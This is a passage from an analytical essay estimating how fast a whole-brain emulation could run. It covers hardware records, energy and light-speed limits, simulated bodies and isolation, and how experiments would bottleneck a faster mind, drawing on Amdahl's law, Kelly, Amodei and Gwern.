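Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set the current record in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), running the circuit at k = 22.7 on four Graphcore AI chips. Their survey of earlier results, converted to k, shows how simulation speeds have improved.

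| Year | Hardware | k for the cortical circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 |
| 2022 | Two server computers | 1.9 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 |

Graphcore's chips have 1,472 cores each, and every core has its own small, fast memory. A core can look up any of its synapses in six clock ticks, while a core in a conventional processor might wait hundreds. Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the synapses so that each core receives signals from only one group of neurons and has less to search through. Delivering the signals still took the most time, and updating the neurons took the least. The timing excludes copying the results off the chips, as is normal for this test, but an emulation that had to speak or move could not skip that step.

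When the team doubled the hardware to eight chips, k fell to 15.6. Each core had less work, but signals had to travel between more chips. This is why speeds for small circuits can't simply be scaled up. The record run had about 19,000 neurons on each chip. A human brain at the same density would fill about 4.5 million chips, and would reach a k of 22.7 only if communication among millions of chips were no slower than among four. With fewer chips, each would carry more neurons and run more slowly. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* found that a single high-end GPU stayed faster than real time only up to about 100,000 neurons and three billion synapses.

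Connections in a real brain are easier to handle than those in the test circuit. The test circuit links its neurons at random, so placing any two of them together gives no advantage, but most connections in the whole brain are local, which Feng and colleagues could exploit. Quadrupling the number of machines for their whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, achieved 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. But for a model half the size, efficiency fell to 71% at 18,432 machines because the processors finished their own work before the messages arrived.

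The record run also shows why the measured speedup is so far below Hanson's million. At k = 22.7, each 0.1-millisecond step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,150 cycles of Graphcore's clock. Hanson allowed 10,000 cycles for a neuron's entire 20-millisecond reaction, but that reaction spans 200 steps and so takes 1.6 million cycles, about 160 times as many. The clock is also about 360 times slower than the fastest circuits he had in mind. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole nearly 60,000-fold gap between his estimate and the measurement.

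### Physical limits and present hardware

Better design can close a 160-fold gap in the number of ticks. An accelerator engineer commenting under the LessWrong post proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, so that all the connections can be processed at once. He estimated that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than the brain. A language model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. At the same ratio, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need the silicon of nearly 180 million H100s. Accelerated analogue chips already work on a similar principle, but they hold so few synapses that, by the estimate of Schöfmann and colleagues, even the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 of them.

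The post's author replied that the speed of light would limit how fast that much silicon could run. A flat chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. If the brain's clock runs at about 1,000 ticks a second, as the engineer had assumed, k could not exceed 300. The engineer answered that nobody would run the whole machine from one clock. Separate chips could each handle part of the network and pass results along by optical fibre.

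The engineer seems to be right, because no single clock synchronises the brain either. Each signal only has to arrive within the time it takes in the brain, divided by k. A fibre conducting at 120 metres per second carries a signal across 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. At k = 1,000 the machine has 1.25 microseconds, and a signal at half the speed of light covers about 190 metres in that time. A large building could therefore hold an emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, provided that its switches added almost no delay. At k = 1,000,000 the limit is about 19 centimetres, so the machine would have to be about as small as a brain, though parts connected by slower fibres could be farther apart.

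Energy is the other constraint. The record run used 13 billionths of a joule each time a signal reached a synapse. At the same efficiency, a hundred trillion synapses, each receiving about three signals a second, would need about 4 megawatts at k = 1, and the power rises in proportion to k. At k = 1,000 the emulation would use 4 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. At k = 1,000,000 it would use more electricity than the world now generates.

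Those figures are for present hardware. A living brain does the same work on about 20 watts, so a machine as efficient as a brain would need only 20 kilowatts at k = 1,000, and neither its power supply nor its size would be a problem. At k = 1,000,000 it would need 20 megawatts, which is modest for a data centre, but signal delays would require the machine to be not much larger than a skull. It would then produce more than a hundred times as much heat per litre as the core of a nuclear reactor. Hanson's condition about cooling would therefore be very hard to meet at the speed he proposes, even with hardware far more efficient than any that exists.

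## What surroundings would a sped-up brain need?

A sped-up brain needs a body and surroundings that run as fast as it does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the simulation among three programs. A brain emulator models the brain and its chemistry. A body simulator turns the brain's commands into movement and sends back what the body feels. An environment simulator simulates the world around the body, and is also the easiest place to bring in messages from outside the simulation.

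One option is to connect the brain to a robot body, but no robot can walk or pick things up a thousand times faster than a person, so a fast emulation would need a simulated body. Everything in the simulation has to keep pace with the brain's subjective time. At a speedup of 1,000 times (k = 1,000), the simulated sun must rise every 86 seconds of real time, and blood sugar that normally takes half an hour to climb after a meal must climb in 1.8 seconds.

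### The cost of a body and a room

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate surroundings, which give the brain enough of the right signals to function, from convincing ones, which the emulated person could hardly tell from reality. They thought the game engines of 2008 might already be adequate for testing, but they expected that a person who had to live there would find it confining. A researcher who will spend subjective years at a desk therefore needs surroundings that are close to convincing.

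The body's skeleton is easy to simulate, and an ordinary workstation could already run a model with 200 rigid bones when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote. Soft tissue takes more computation. One simulation of 30 arm and shoulder muscles took 240 seconds per frame on a single processor. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled this up to the body's roughly 600 muscles and estimated that simulating them would take about 100 trillion operations a second. Hormones and nutrients add little computation because the body has only 2,000 to 2,500 such small compounds, and most of their levels change over a second or longer.

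The spinal cord is a less obvious requirement. It has only about one neuron for every 6,000 in the brain, so simulating it takes very little extra computing, but some of what people learn about standing and walking may be stored there. If a project scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, the emulated person might spend subjective months almost paralysed while learning to use it. At k = 1,000, three such months would pass in just over two hours, which would hardly delay the project, but the person would still live through all three months.

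Vision needs more computation than any other sense. Sandberg and Bostrom quote an estimate of 518 to 1,037 trillion operations a second for realistic video at 30 frames a second. They think this may be too high, because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view and the program could draw the rest in less detail. Simulating sound in a room two metres long, wide and high takes up to 16 trillion operations a second. Touch needs less computation but may need a thousand updates a second to feel right. Simulated smell was unexplored, but a simple model would probably be enough. A plausible meal would require a detailed simulation of the inside of the mouth. Sandberg and Bostrom put the total for all the senses at several hundred trillion operations a second.

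A reasonable round figure for simulating the body and room is 500 trillion operations a second. By the same roadmap's estimates, the brain needs a billion billion operations a second if simple model neurons are enough, and 10,000 times as many if each neuron needs detailed electrical modelling. The body and room therefore account for at most about 0.05% of the computation. Raising k multiplies both amounts of computation equally, so that percentage stays the same. The table shows how many H100s this would take, at 67 trillion operations a second each.

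| Requirement | k = 1 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to draw each picture | 33 milliseconds | 33 microseconds | 33 nanoseconds |
| Time for each update to touch | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond |
| H100s for the body and senses | 8 | 7,500 | 7.5 million |

The time limits are harder to meet than the requirements for total computation. At a speedup where the forces on a fingertip must be worked out within a microsecond, the brain model needs a new step every tenth of a microsecond, so a machine that can run the brain should also be able to compute those forces. At k = 1,000,000, a picture must be drawn in 33 nanoseconds, which is about 100 ticks of a 3 GHz processor, and only purpose-built circuits could do it. The simulation can be somewhat inaccurate, because people accept a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and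 about 3% when they are.

### Simulated worlds for fast chips

The nearest real case is the BrainScaleS chips. According to *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, the 10,000-fold speed-up planned for the first generation influenced most of the design, because every neuron fires 10,000 times as often and traffic between neurons grows in proportion.

Schreiber and colleagues simulated the virtual bee's world on a small processor that, according to *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, also calculates changes to synapses. In each step, the processor works out the bee's position and heading. It signals the heading to the network through four compass inputs, and the apparent movement of the scene past each eye through two more. The network's two motor neurons, one for each side, steer the bee as two tracks steer a tank. The processor then moves the bee and starts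 again. Between steps, it also adjusts the synapses and runs the experiment.

Because the whole loop between the simulated bees and their surroundings stayed on the chip, the team could improve the bees through artificial evolution. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* reports that 200 generations of 1,000 bees took about 12 hours instead of 448 days, and that the evolved bees circled their nest more tightly. A search through neuron settings took 14 minutes instead of 9.6 days.

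Connecting the chip to real objects was much harder. The engineers built the robot that moved a light sensor over a surface with the kind of actuators that position the heads in hard drives, because these respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds. The network steered the sensor to the brightest point. The team also considered having the network solve a maze on a screen, and had calculated that the light could change fast enough. But the fastest oscillation they achieved took about 10 milliseconds, or ten seconds of the network's time, so the chip could control this environment only in slow motion.

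In *Closing the loop*, Stradmann and Schemmel (2024) chose an electric motor instead, because motors need precise timing. Six of the chip's 512 neurons switched the current in the motor's coils. The motor's nominal speed was 205 turns a minute, or one turn every five minutes in the network's time. Even at 10,000 turns a minute, each turn would take six seconds of network time. The connection to the outside could carry 1.5 million signals a second, or 1,500 for each second of network time. That would be enough for a few hundred nerve fibres firing several times a second, whereas a human optic nerve has about a million fibres.

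Stradmann and Schemmel point out that simulated worlds have the opposite weakness. They can in principle be as complex as researchers like, but limits on running time often force researchers to make both the world and the network smaller and simpler. The bee's world was a flat plane with a nest on it, so it doesn't show whether surroundings fit for a person could run at k = 1,000.

### Isolation and company

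Myers's warning about isolation has experimental support. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

A camera and a microphone in an ordinary office would be of limited help to a sped-up brain, because what it saw and heard would change so slowly. At k = 1,000, a colleague who crosses the room in five seconds would seem to take 83 minutes. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* uses the term "perceptual isolation" for exposure to unvarying input. People get used to such input and filter it out, and the effects can then resemble those of having no input.

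According to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*, no subject in the psychologist Donald Hebb's research on severe deprivation lasted longer than six days. Cameron, a psychiatrist, ran some of his studies for up to 35 days, but he also used drugs and more force, so his studies don't show what a willing person could endure.

Shorter and milder sensory deprivation also has effects. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared 18 people prone to hallucinations with 18 who were not. Both groups reported slightly more perceptual distortions and less pleasure in a secluded office than in ordinary conditions, and the effects grew when the experimenters removed light and sound. In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, proneness to hallucination was the best predictor of how often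 people had psychotic-like experiences, and anxiety also predicted them. A project could therefore scan someone who is not anxious or prone to hallucinations, which should reduce the risk but not remove it.

*Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that people who spent up to seven days without sights, sounds or touch became more suggestible. For a researcher, this may be as serious a problem as hallucination, because a suggestible person would be a poor judge of ideas, including their own.

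A good simulated body and room should prevent most of this, but the emulation would still have no company. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* finds that a few days or weeks of reduced social or environmental stimulation can bring on depressive symptoms and loss of motivation, for example in prisoners and polar researchers. Some people live alone for years by choice, and a project might look for one of them to emulate. But at k = 1,000, the emulation would experience a decade alone in under four days, and the research plans that motivate the speed-up would take subjective centuries, far longer than any isolation covered by the evidence.

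An emulation could slow down to talk to ordinary people, but this would greatly reduce its average speed. Suppose it normally runs at k = 1,000 and drops to k = 1 for one hour of conversation in each subjective day. The other 23 hours take 83 seconds of outside time and the conversation takes an hour, so the emulation gets 24 subjective hours in about 61 minutes, an average k of about 23.5. Running at k = 1,000,000 between conversations would raise the average only to 24. If the emulation that normally runs at 1,000 had one such conversation per subjective week instead, its average would be 144. It could exchange letters without slowing down, but at k = 1,000 a reply that took an hour would seem to take 42 days.

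The brain's companions therefore have to be mainly other emulations running at the same speed, which makes its surroundings much more expensive. On the earlier estimate of 20,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, a companion costs $40,000 an hour at k = 5. A body and room at that speed would need about 37 processors, or $75 an hour. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* is right that an environment is much cheaper than a mind, but only if the environment contains no other minds.

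Money spent on companions for a sped-up brain need not be wasted, since they can do research too. The cheapest way to get them is to copy one scan, which avoids scanning a second brain. Ten copies of one person would have plenty to talk about after a few subjective years of separate work, though they would all share that person's blind spots. Programs that only hold conversations would cost far less than copies or newly scanned people, but nobody knows whether a person could stay well for decades with only such programs for company.

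### Computers that cannot keep up

A researcher in software also needs a computer, and a simulated room can't supply a fast one. At k = 1,000,000, a 3 GHz processor would seem to run at 3 kHz, and a screen that refreshes 60 times a second would change once every 4.6 subjective hours. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, a little slower than sound normally travels in air.

| Ordinary event | As experienced at k = 1,000 | As experienced at k = 1,000,000 |
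|---|---|---|
| One refresh of a 60 Hz screen | 17 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| A reply from a server after 20 milliseconds | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Compiling a program for 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes | 347 days |
| An overnight simulation of 10 hours | 1.1 years | 1,140 years |

The emulation's computer could not be sped up as much as its desk and chair. A 3 GHz processor ticks every 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so one that seemed normal to the emulation at k = 1,000 would have to tick every 0.33 picoseconds. The fastest circuits in Hanson's estimate take 1.5 picoseconds to switch once, and a processor typically needs ten or more switches in a row for each tick. With those circuits, an ordinary processor could keep pace with the emulation only up to a k of about 20.

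Many computer programs are long chains of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A building full of processors would run such a chain no faster than a single processor. This limit doesn't apply to the brain, because its neurons react slowly and work in parallel.

Work that can be divided among many processors would be slowed less. At k = 1,000,000, one H100 would give the emulation 67 million operations per subjective second, and a thousand would give it 67 billion. A connection of a billion bits a second would deliver about 125 characters of plain text every subjective second, around five times as fast as most people read. The emulation could read, write and do mathematics on paper at full speed, but programming and large calculations would be slow for it.

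A fast mind that has to wait for its computer could get more done by working on many projects at once. Suppose a programmer spends 54 minutes of each hour thinking and typing, and 6 minutes waiting for the computer. At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, the 54 minutes shrink to about 3 milliseconds, but the wait is still 6 minutes, so the emulation works only ten times faster than the programmer. If it writes code for 100 separate projects and runs it all at once on 100 computers, it does 100 hours of ordinary work in about 6 minutes, which is a thousand times faster.

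That is a large gain, but it uses very little of the emulation's speed. A six-minute wait lasts more than 11 subjective years, and the emulation would need about 111,000 projects to fill it. Each result would also arrive 11 subjective years after the emulation wrote the code, so it would have to relearn its own program before fixing the first error, though this would take almost no outside time. It could also spend some of those years writing thorough notes, or better software for splitting programs into parallel parts. Even 100,000 subjective years of work on such software would take only about five weeks outside, if the work needed no testing along the way.

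How well this reply works depends on the projects. A large video game may have a hundred separate to-do items, and one programmer could write them all before testing any. Someone trying to improve a single algorithm usually needs the result of one test to decide what to try next. Having 100,000 other projects doesn't bring that result any sooner, nor does it speed up simulations that stand in for laboratory experiments.

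Operators could pause the emulation whenever it had nothing to do but wait, and the next result would seem to it to arrive at once. Pausing would remove the boredom and the cost of running an idle brain, but the project would take just as long in the outside world.

### Who would notice the speed-up?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a simulated society that gets more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants can't detect the change, because their clocks and neighbours speed up by the same factor as their thoughts. If they have a window on the real world, they see it slow down, and the people in it seem slower "but not dumber". People outside see the society speed up.

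The virtual bees fit this description. Each flight was the same as it would have been at ordinary speed, and only the experimenters gained, by getting more than a year of evolution overnight. An emulated research group in a perfectly matched world would be in the same position. Its members would need a whole career to do a career's work, with results no better than at k = 1, and only people outside would notice that the research was fast.

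Those people would also have to absorb it. If an emulation at k = 1,000 finished one paper every subjective month, a new paper would come out every 44 minutes, or 33 a day. A human colleague who took an hour over each could read about eight in a working day. Hutter expects that outsiders would at first record a sped-up society and study it in slow motion, falling further behind, and that its activity might eventually look to them like noise, because an efficient society would compress its information and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. A research project could probably avoid this. Hutter allows that the inhabitants could choose to pass on information as fast as outsiders could digest it, and a group that exists to produce results for outsiders would have good reason to do so.

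Hutter also considers speeding up only the mind or only its surroundings. Faster surroundings would give the mind more information for each decision. A faster mind would have more time to think about each observation but fewer observations to think about, so its decisions would be better reasoned but less well informed. He suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

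A practical emulation would be in a mixture of these situations. Its body, room and companions could keep pace with it, but its computers and everything in the physical world would seem slow. Lowering k makes the tools seem faster and saves money, so the best speed for a task may be well below the maximum. At k = 1,000, data that arrive once a day come 2.7 subjective years apart. That might not matter to a mathematician, but a biologist would probably finish learning what they could from each batch long before the next arrived.

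## How far would real-world experiments hold back a faster mind?

Waiting for experiments limits how much a researcher gains from thinking faster, just as waiting for a computer limits a programmer. If a programmer spends a tenth of each hour waiting, thinking faster can make them work at most ten times faster.

Amdahl's law gives the general rule. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for programs that can only partly run in parallel, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. For research, let f be the fraction of a project's time that goes on thinking. If thinking runs k times faster, it takes f/k of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore speeds up by

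S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | S at k = 1,000 | S at k = 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.98 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |

A ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two of experiments. With a speed-up of k = 1,000, the thinking would take three days, but the experiments would still take two years. Raising k to 1,000,000 would cut the thinking to four minutes, shortening the project by only three more days. Even at k = 5, the optimistic figure for present hardware, the project would take 3.6 years, achieving more than half of the greatest possible gain.

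The emulation would spend most of its subjective time waiting for experiments. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a one-week experiment lasts about 19 subjective years, long enough for the emulation to forget much of the reasoning behind it. At k = 1,000,000, it lasts about 19,000 years.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project itself stays the same, but a fast thinker would probably plan it differently. A second formula allows for that. Let W be the time the thinking would take at normal speed, m the number of rounds of experiments that have to follow one another, and t the length of each round. The project then takes

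T = W/k + m × t

Experiments that can run side by side count as one round. A faster brain shrinks only the first term, so anyone who expects more from it has to explain how it would reduce m or t.

### A year in a sealed chamber

Gwern Branwen, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, examines the value of fast thinking using a device from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter a chamber whose door opens once a day. A year passes inside for each day outside, so k is 365. They have only what they brought, and they cannot leave or send a message until the door opens again.

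Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the chamber. Researchers would have to guess in advance every book, ingredient and spare part they might need. A failed hard drive or the need for one email from a colleague could stall the project for the rest of the year. Even combining published studies often requires asking the original researchers for missing numbers. A small group with no outside critics can also spend months on a mistake that a colleague elsewhere would have spotted. The occupants also age a year each time they use the chamber, so a scientist who used it to earn a dozen doctorates would be middle-aged by the end.

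Some people might still pay to use it. Google could put its Android programmers inside and get a year's worth of fixes the next day, though it would still have to test, review and deliver them at ordinary speed. Hedge funds could take in their market data and gain a valuable head start on their rivals. Pure mathematicians could work there too, but Gwern doubts that much mathematics is urgent enough to justify the expense.

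An emulation would avoid most of these problems. It would be connected to the outside world, so at k = 365 it would wait six minutes for a web page that takes a second to load, where a person in the chamber might wait a year. It could switch to another task or slow itself down while waiting. Power stations and chip factories outside would keep it supplied, and it would not age, so it could complete the dozen doctorates. Gwern concludes that an emulation could use its speed quite effectively, and suspects that sceptics imagine it locked in the chamber.

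An outside connection is a good solution to the emulation's isolation, but it only provides answers that somebody already has. If nobody has the answer, someone still has to do the experiment, and the emulation has to wait for the result.

The chamber is better than an emulation in one respect, because real objects inside it age as fast as the people do. Gwern suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, to find out in about 28 years of outside time whether a disk will be readable after 10,000, and to run ageing experiments on primates. A thirty-year study of monkeys would take a month. An emulation couldn't speed up a real monkey, because only its simulated surroundings keep pace with it, and a simulated monkey would age only in ways its programmers already understood.

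### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly made this waiting his main objection in his September 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He was answering a forecast in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to several laboratories and has the parts for a nanotechnology device two days later. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He called the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself "thinkism".

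Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading everything published so far, because the necessary data do not exist. Collecting them takes months or years, and a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He still expects AI to accelerate discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would.

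The essay claims that experiments will often limit the speed of research, which follows from Amdahl's law whenever f is below 1. It also claims that thinking may be only a small part of science, which would make f small. If thinking took a fifth of the time, even an infinitely fast mind would do research only 1.25 times as fast.

Kelly did not measure f, and it is hard to measure. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical, but it can take up most of a project. Richard Lenski's study of evolution in bacteria began in 1988 and took until 2010 to reach 50,000 generations, and the bacteria would not have divided any sooner if he and his colleagues had thought faster.

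In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly says that intelligence also needs imagination, perseverance and experience. An emulation of a good scientist would have these qualities from the start, but it would still face the shortage of data.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) reply that experiments are probably nowhere near their top speed. They argue that laboratories already want more good scientists than they can find or afford, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had also found the fastest possible way to run every experiment. With more scientists, they would find quicker methods. For instance, a researcher waiting for a silicon crystal to grow might think of a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel add that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff but not about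 how slowly natural processes run.

This is a good reason to expect t to fall, though it doesn't tell us how far. Thinking time and experiment time also add up, whereas the argument assumes that research has a single bottleneck at any moment. In the ten-year project above, thinking takes most of the time at k = 1, so the laboratory would be right to want more thinkers. But once k passes 4, the experiments take longer than the thinking, and this requires no coincidence. Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that a thousandfold increase in intelligence might bring a thousand years of new science in one year, provided that experiments do not become a significant limit within that range, which Kelly disputes.

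### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. An emulation would be faster than a human but no smarter, so whatever holds back Amodei's AI should hold back the emulation too.

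Amodei lists five kinds of limit. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some data are missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, ethics and habits, and the laws of physics impose others. He expects a highly intelligent mind to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by developing a cell test to replace an animal test.

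He estimates that such an AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent if each line of research has a fixed delay but many lines can run at once, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 years of progress per year. Suppose a new treatment needs six rounds of experiments lasting six months each. The first treatment would take at least three years, but a thousand could arrive together at the end of the third year. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites the corresponding rule from computing, Gustafson's law, by which extra capacity can do more work in the same time even when it cannot finish a fixed job sooner.

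Amodei's optimism rests on his view of how biology advances. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. These discoveries often come from the same few people and could often have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from a bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

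The example is less clear than he suggests. In the 1980s, biologists had only noticed a strange pattern of repeated DNA. In the 2000s, some guessed its purpose by comparing it with published virus sequences, and others confirmed the guess by experiment. A faster thinker could have made the comparison as soon as enough sequences existed, but somebody still had to produce the sequences beforehand and test the guess afterward.

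### Needing fewer rounds

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a fast mind could speed up experiments by choosing them better, running many at once, making them more efficient and running each one faster. The first two would reduce m, the number of rounds.

Self-driving laboratories, in which a program chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, provide some evidence on how much choosing experiments well reduces the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies containing 63 comparisons. In the median case, the program needed a sixth as many experiments as the comparison method to get an equally good result. In one search through 2,121 catalyst compositions, the best programs needed as few as a twentieth as many. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables.

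If the experiments in the ten-year project ran one after another, a sixfold cut would reduce them from two years to four months and raise the upper limit on S from 5 to 30. However, most of the studies used random choice as their comparison, and a competent chemist should do better than that. Most also replayed past experiments, which leaves out many of the difficulties of a working laboratory.

Choosing experiments well can also conflict with running many at once, because a program that uses each result to pick the next test has to wait for that result. If each test takes a week, 100 well-chosen tests in a row take almost two years, while 600 random ones side by side take a week. With enough equipment, a fast mind might finish sooner by running many less carefully chosen tests at once.

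Careful design can sometimes avoid this conflict. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a week. Mixing half of the remaining samples together for each test would find it in ten weeks. A faster method is to number the samples in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit. Each sample goes into the mixtures for the digits where its number has a 1. All ten tests can run in the same week, and the positive results show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1s.

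The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book recommends this kind of exchange in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The researcher runs complicated tests together and then does more thinking to untangle the results, which a sped-up mind has plenty of time to do. But the ten mixtures work only because the researcher could list all 1,000 possibilities beforehand. If the first result raises a question that nobody had thought of, the experiment to answer it can't start until that result arrives.

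The supplement also suggests preparing for several possible answers instead of running the test. In its example, engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used general relativity and one that did not, so the system would work whether or not the theory was right. This is sensible when there are two possible answers and both are easy to prepare for, but it would not help a doctor choose among 10,000 possible drugs for one patient.

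### Getting more from existing data

General relativity is also the supplement's main example of a theory that needed little new data. Newton's theory could not fully explain the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, but Einstein's could. The supplement argues that careful thinkers could therefore tell Einstein was right before Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. On this view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves against bias and cheating, and a better reasoner could manage without that protection.

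According to the supplement, this test came eight years after the theory. That is right only if we count from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the sun should bend starlight and got half the correct figure. The theory he completed in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse, gave the correct one. This history helps the supplement's case, because Einstein corrected his prediction by thinking, before anyone had successfully measured the effect. He could also check his theory against Mercury's orbit. An earlier version from 1913 accounted for less than half of the unexplained drift in that orbit, and the final version accounted for all of it. Astronomers had already recorded the drift, so he didn't have to wait for a new experiment.

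It is harder to say how often this would happen elsewhere. Einstein had a precise measurement that the old theory could not explain, and a new theory with very little room for adjustment. A biologist studying ageing faces thousands of interacting molecules. Evolution could have arranged them in many ways that would work equally well, so someone has to observe them to find out which arrangement exists.

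*Think Twice* gives older examples of ideas that people could have had sooner. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flights came in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody used a microscope to discover cells until the seventeenth century. These cases suggest that what we already know still contains useful discoveries that nobody has noticed. But it is easy to pick out the right materials once we know the answer, and a fast mind would also have to search through the combinations that lead nowhere. It would probably need to test some of them too, as balloonists did.

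AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It has largely achieved one step in the forecast that Kelly dismissed, and Amodei points out that it succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling had not. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so its speed depended on earlier experiments that were slow.

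### Making each round shorter

Some experiments take less time if they are smaller. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the top of the tower takes about 3.4 seconds, while a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 milliseconds, so more than 2,000 small drops fit in the time of one large one. Shrinking the experiment speeds up chemical mixing even more. The time a molecule needs to drift across a container depends on the square of the distance, so a container ten times narrower mixes a hundred times faster.

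Making an experiment smaller speeds it up only where size determines how long it takes. Bacteria in a tiny droplet divide no faster than bacteria in a flask. *Think Twice* suggests that researchers might build artificial chemical networks that copy a cell's processes at higher speed, but they would have to show that the copy behaved like the original.

Many of the large speedups reported for laboratory automation come from running experiments in parallel. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. At half a day each, these would have taken 344 days by hand, so the system was about 40 times faster. But if its 43 batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day. The gain came from handling 16 samples together and working through the night. A chemist who needed the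 result of one experiment to plan the next would have waited about as long as for one done by hand.

In other examples, the wait itself became shorter. One materials laboratory reportedly cut a heating step from two to six hours down to ten minutes. In a robotic synthesis of 20 compounds, the time fell only from 120 hours to 72. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster, which would raise the maximum speedup for the ten-year project from 5 times to 125 times. They warn that fixed biological processes could severely reduce the gain, and the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing or running experiments.

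A faster mind could also spend its spare time inventing better instruments. The supplement gives as a precedent the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Its researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment, which shows how much t can fall during a single project. But the project took more than a decade to reach that point, and an emulation would have to wait for people or machines to build and test each new instrument it designed.

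### Simulation in place of experiment

If a computer can predict the result of an experiment, no one has to run it. This works well for games that a computer can simulate perfectly. AlphaZero, a program the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself on thousands of processors and overtook the strongest existing chess program in about four hours. It didn't need to study anything outside the computer, because the rules of chess determine everything that can happen in a game.

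Simulators only approximate the world that robots have to work in. In 2019, OpenAI gave a robot hand the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice with a Rubik's Cube. The team varied the simulated friction, sizes and weights during training to prepare the hand for the differences between the simulator and reality. The real hand still solved only about one in five of the hardest scrambles.

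In 2023, a University of Zurich team described a racing drone called Swift. It practised the equivalent of nearly a month's flying in a simulator in less than an hour, then won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Before the races, the team had flown a real drone and used the recordings to correct the simulator, so a small amount of real flying made a large amount of simulated flying useful.

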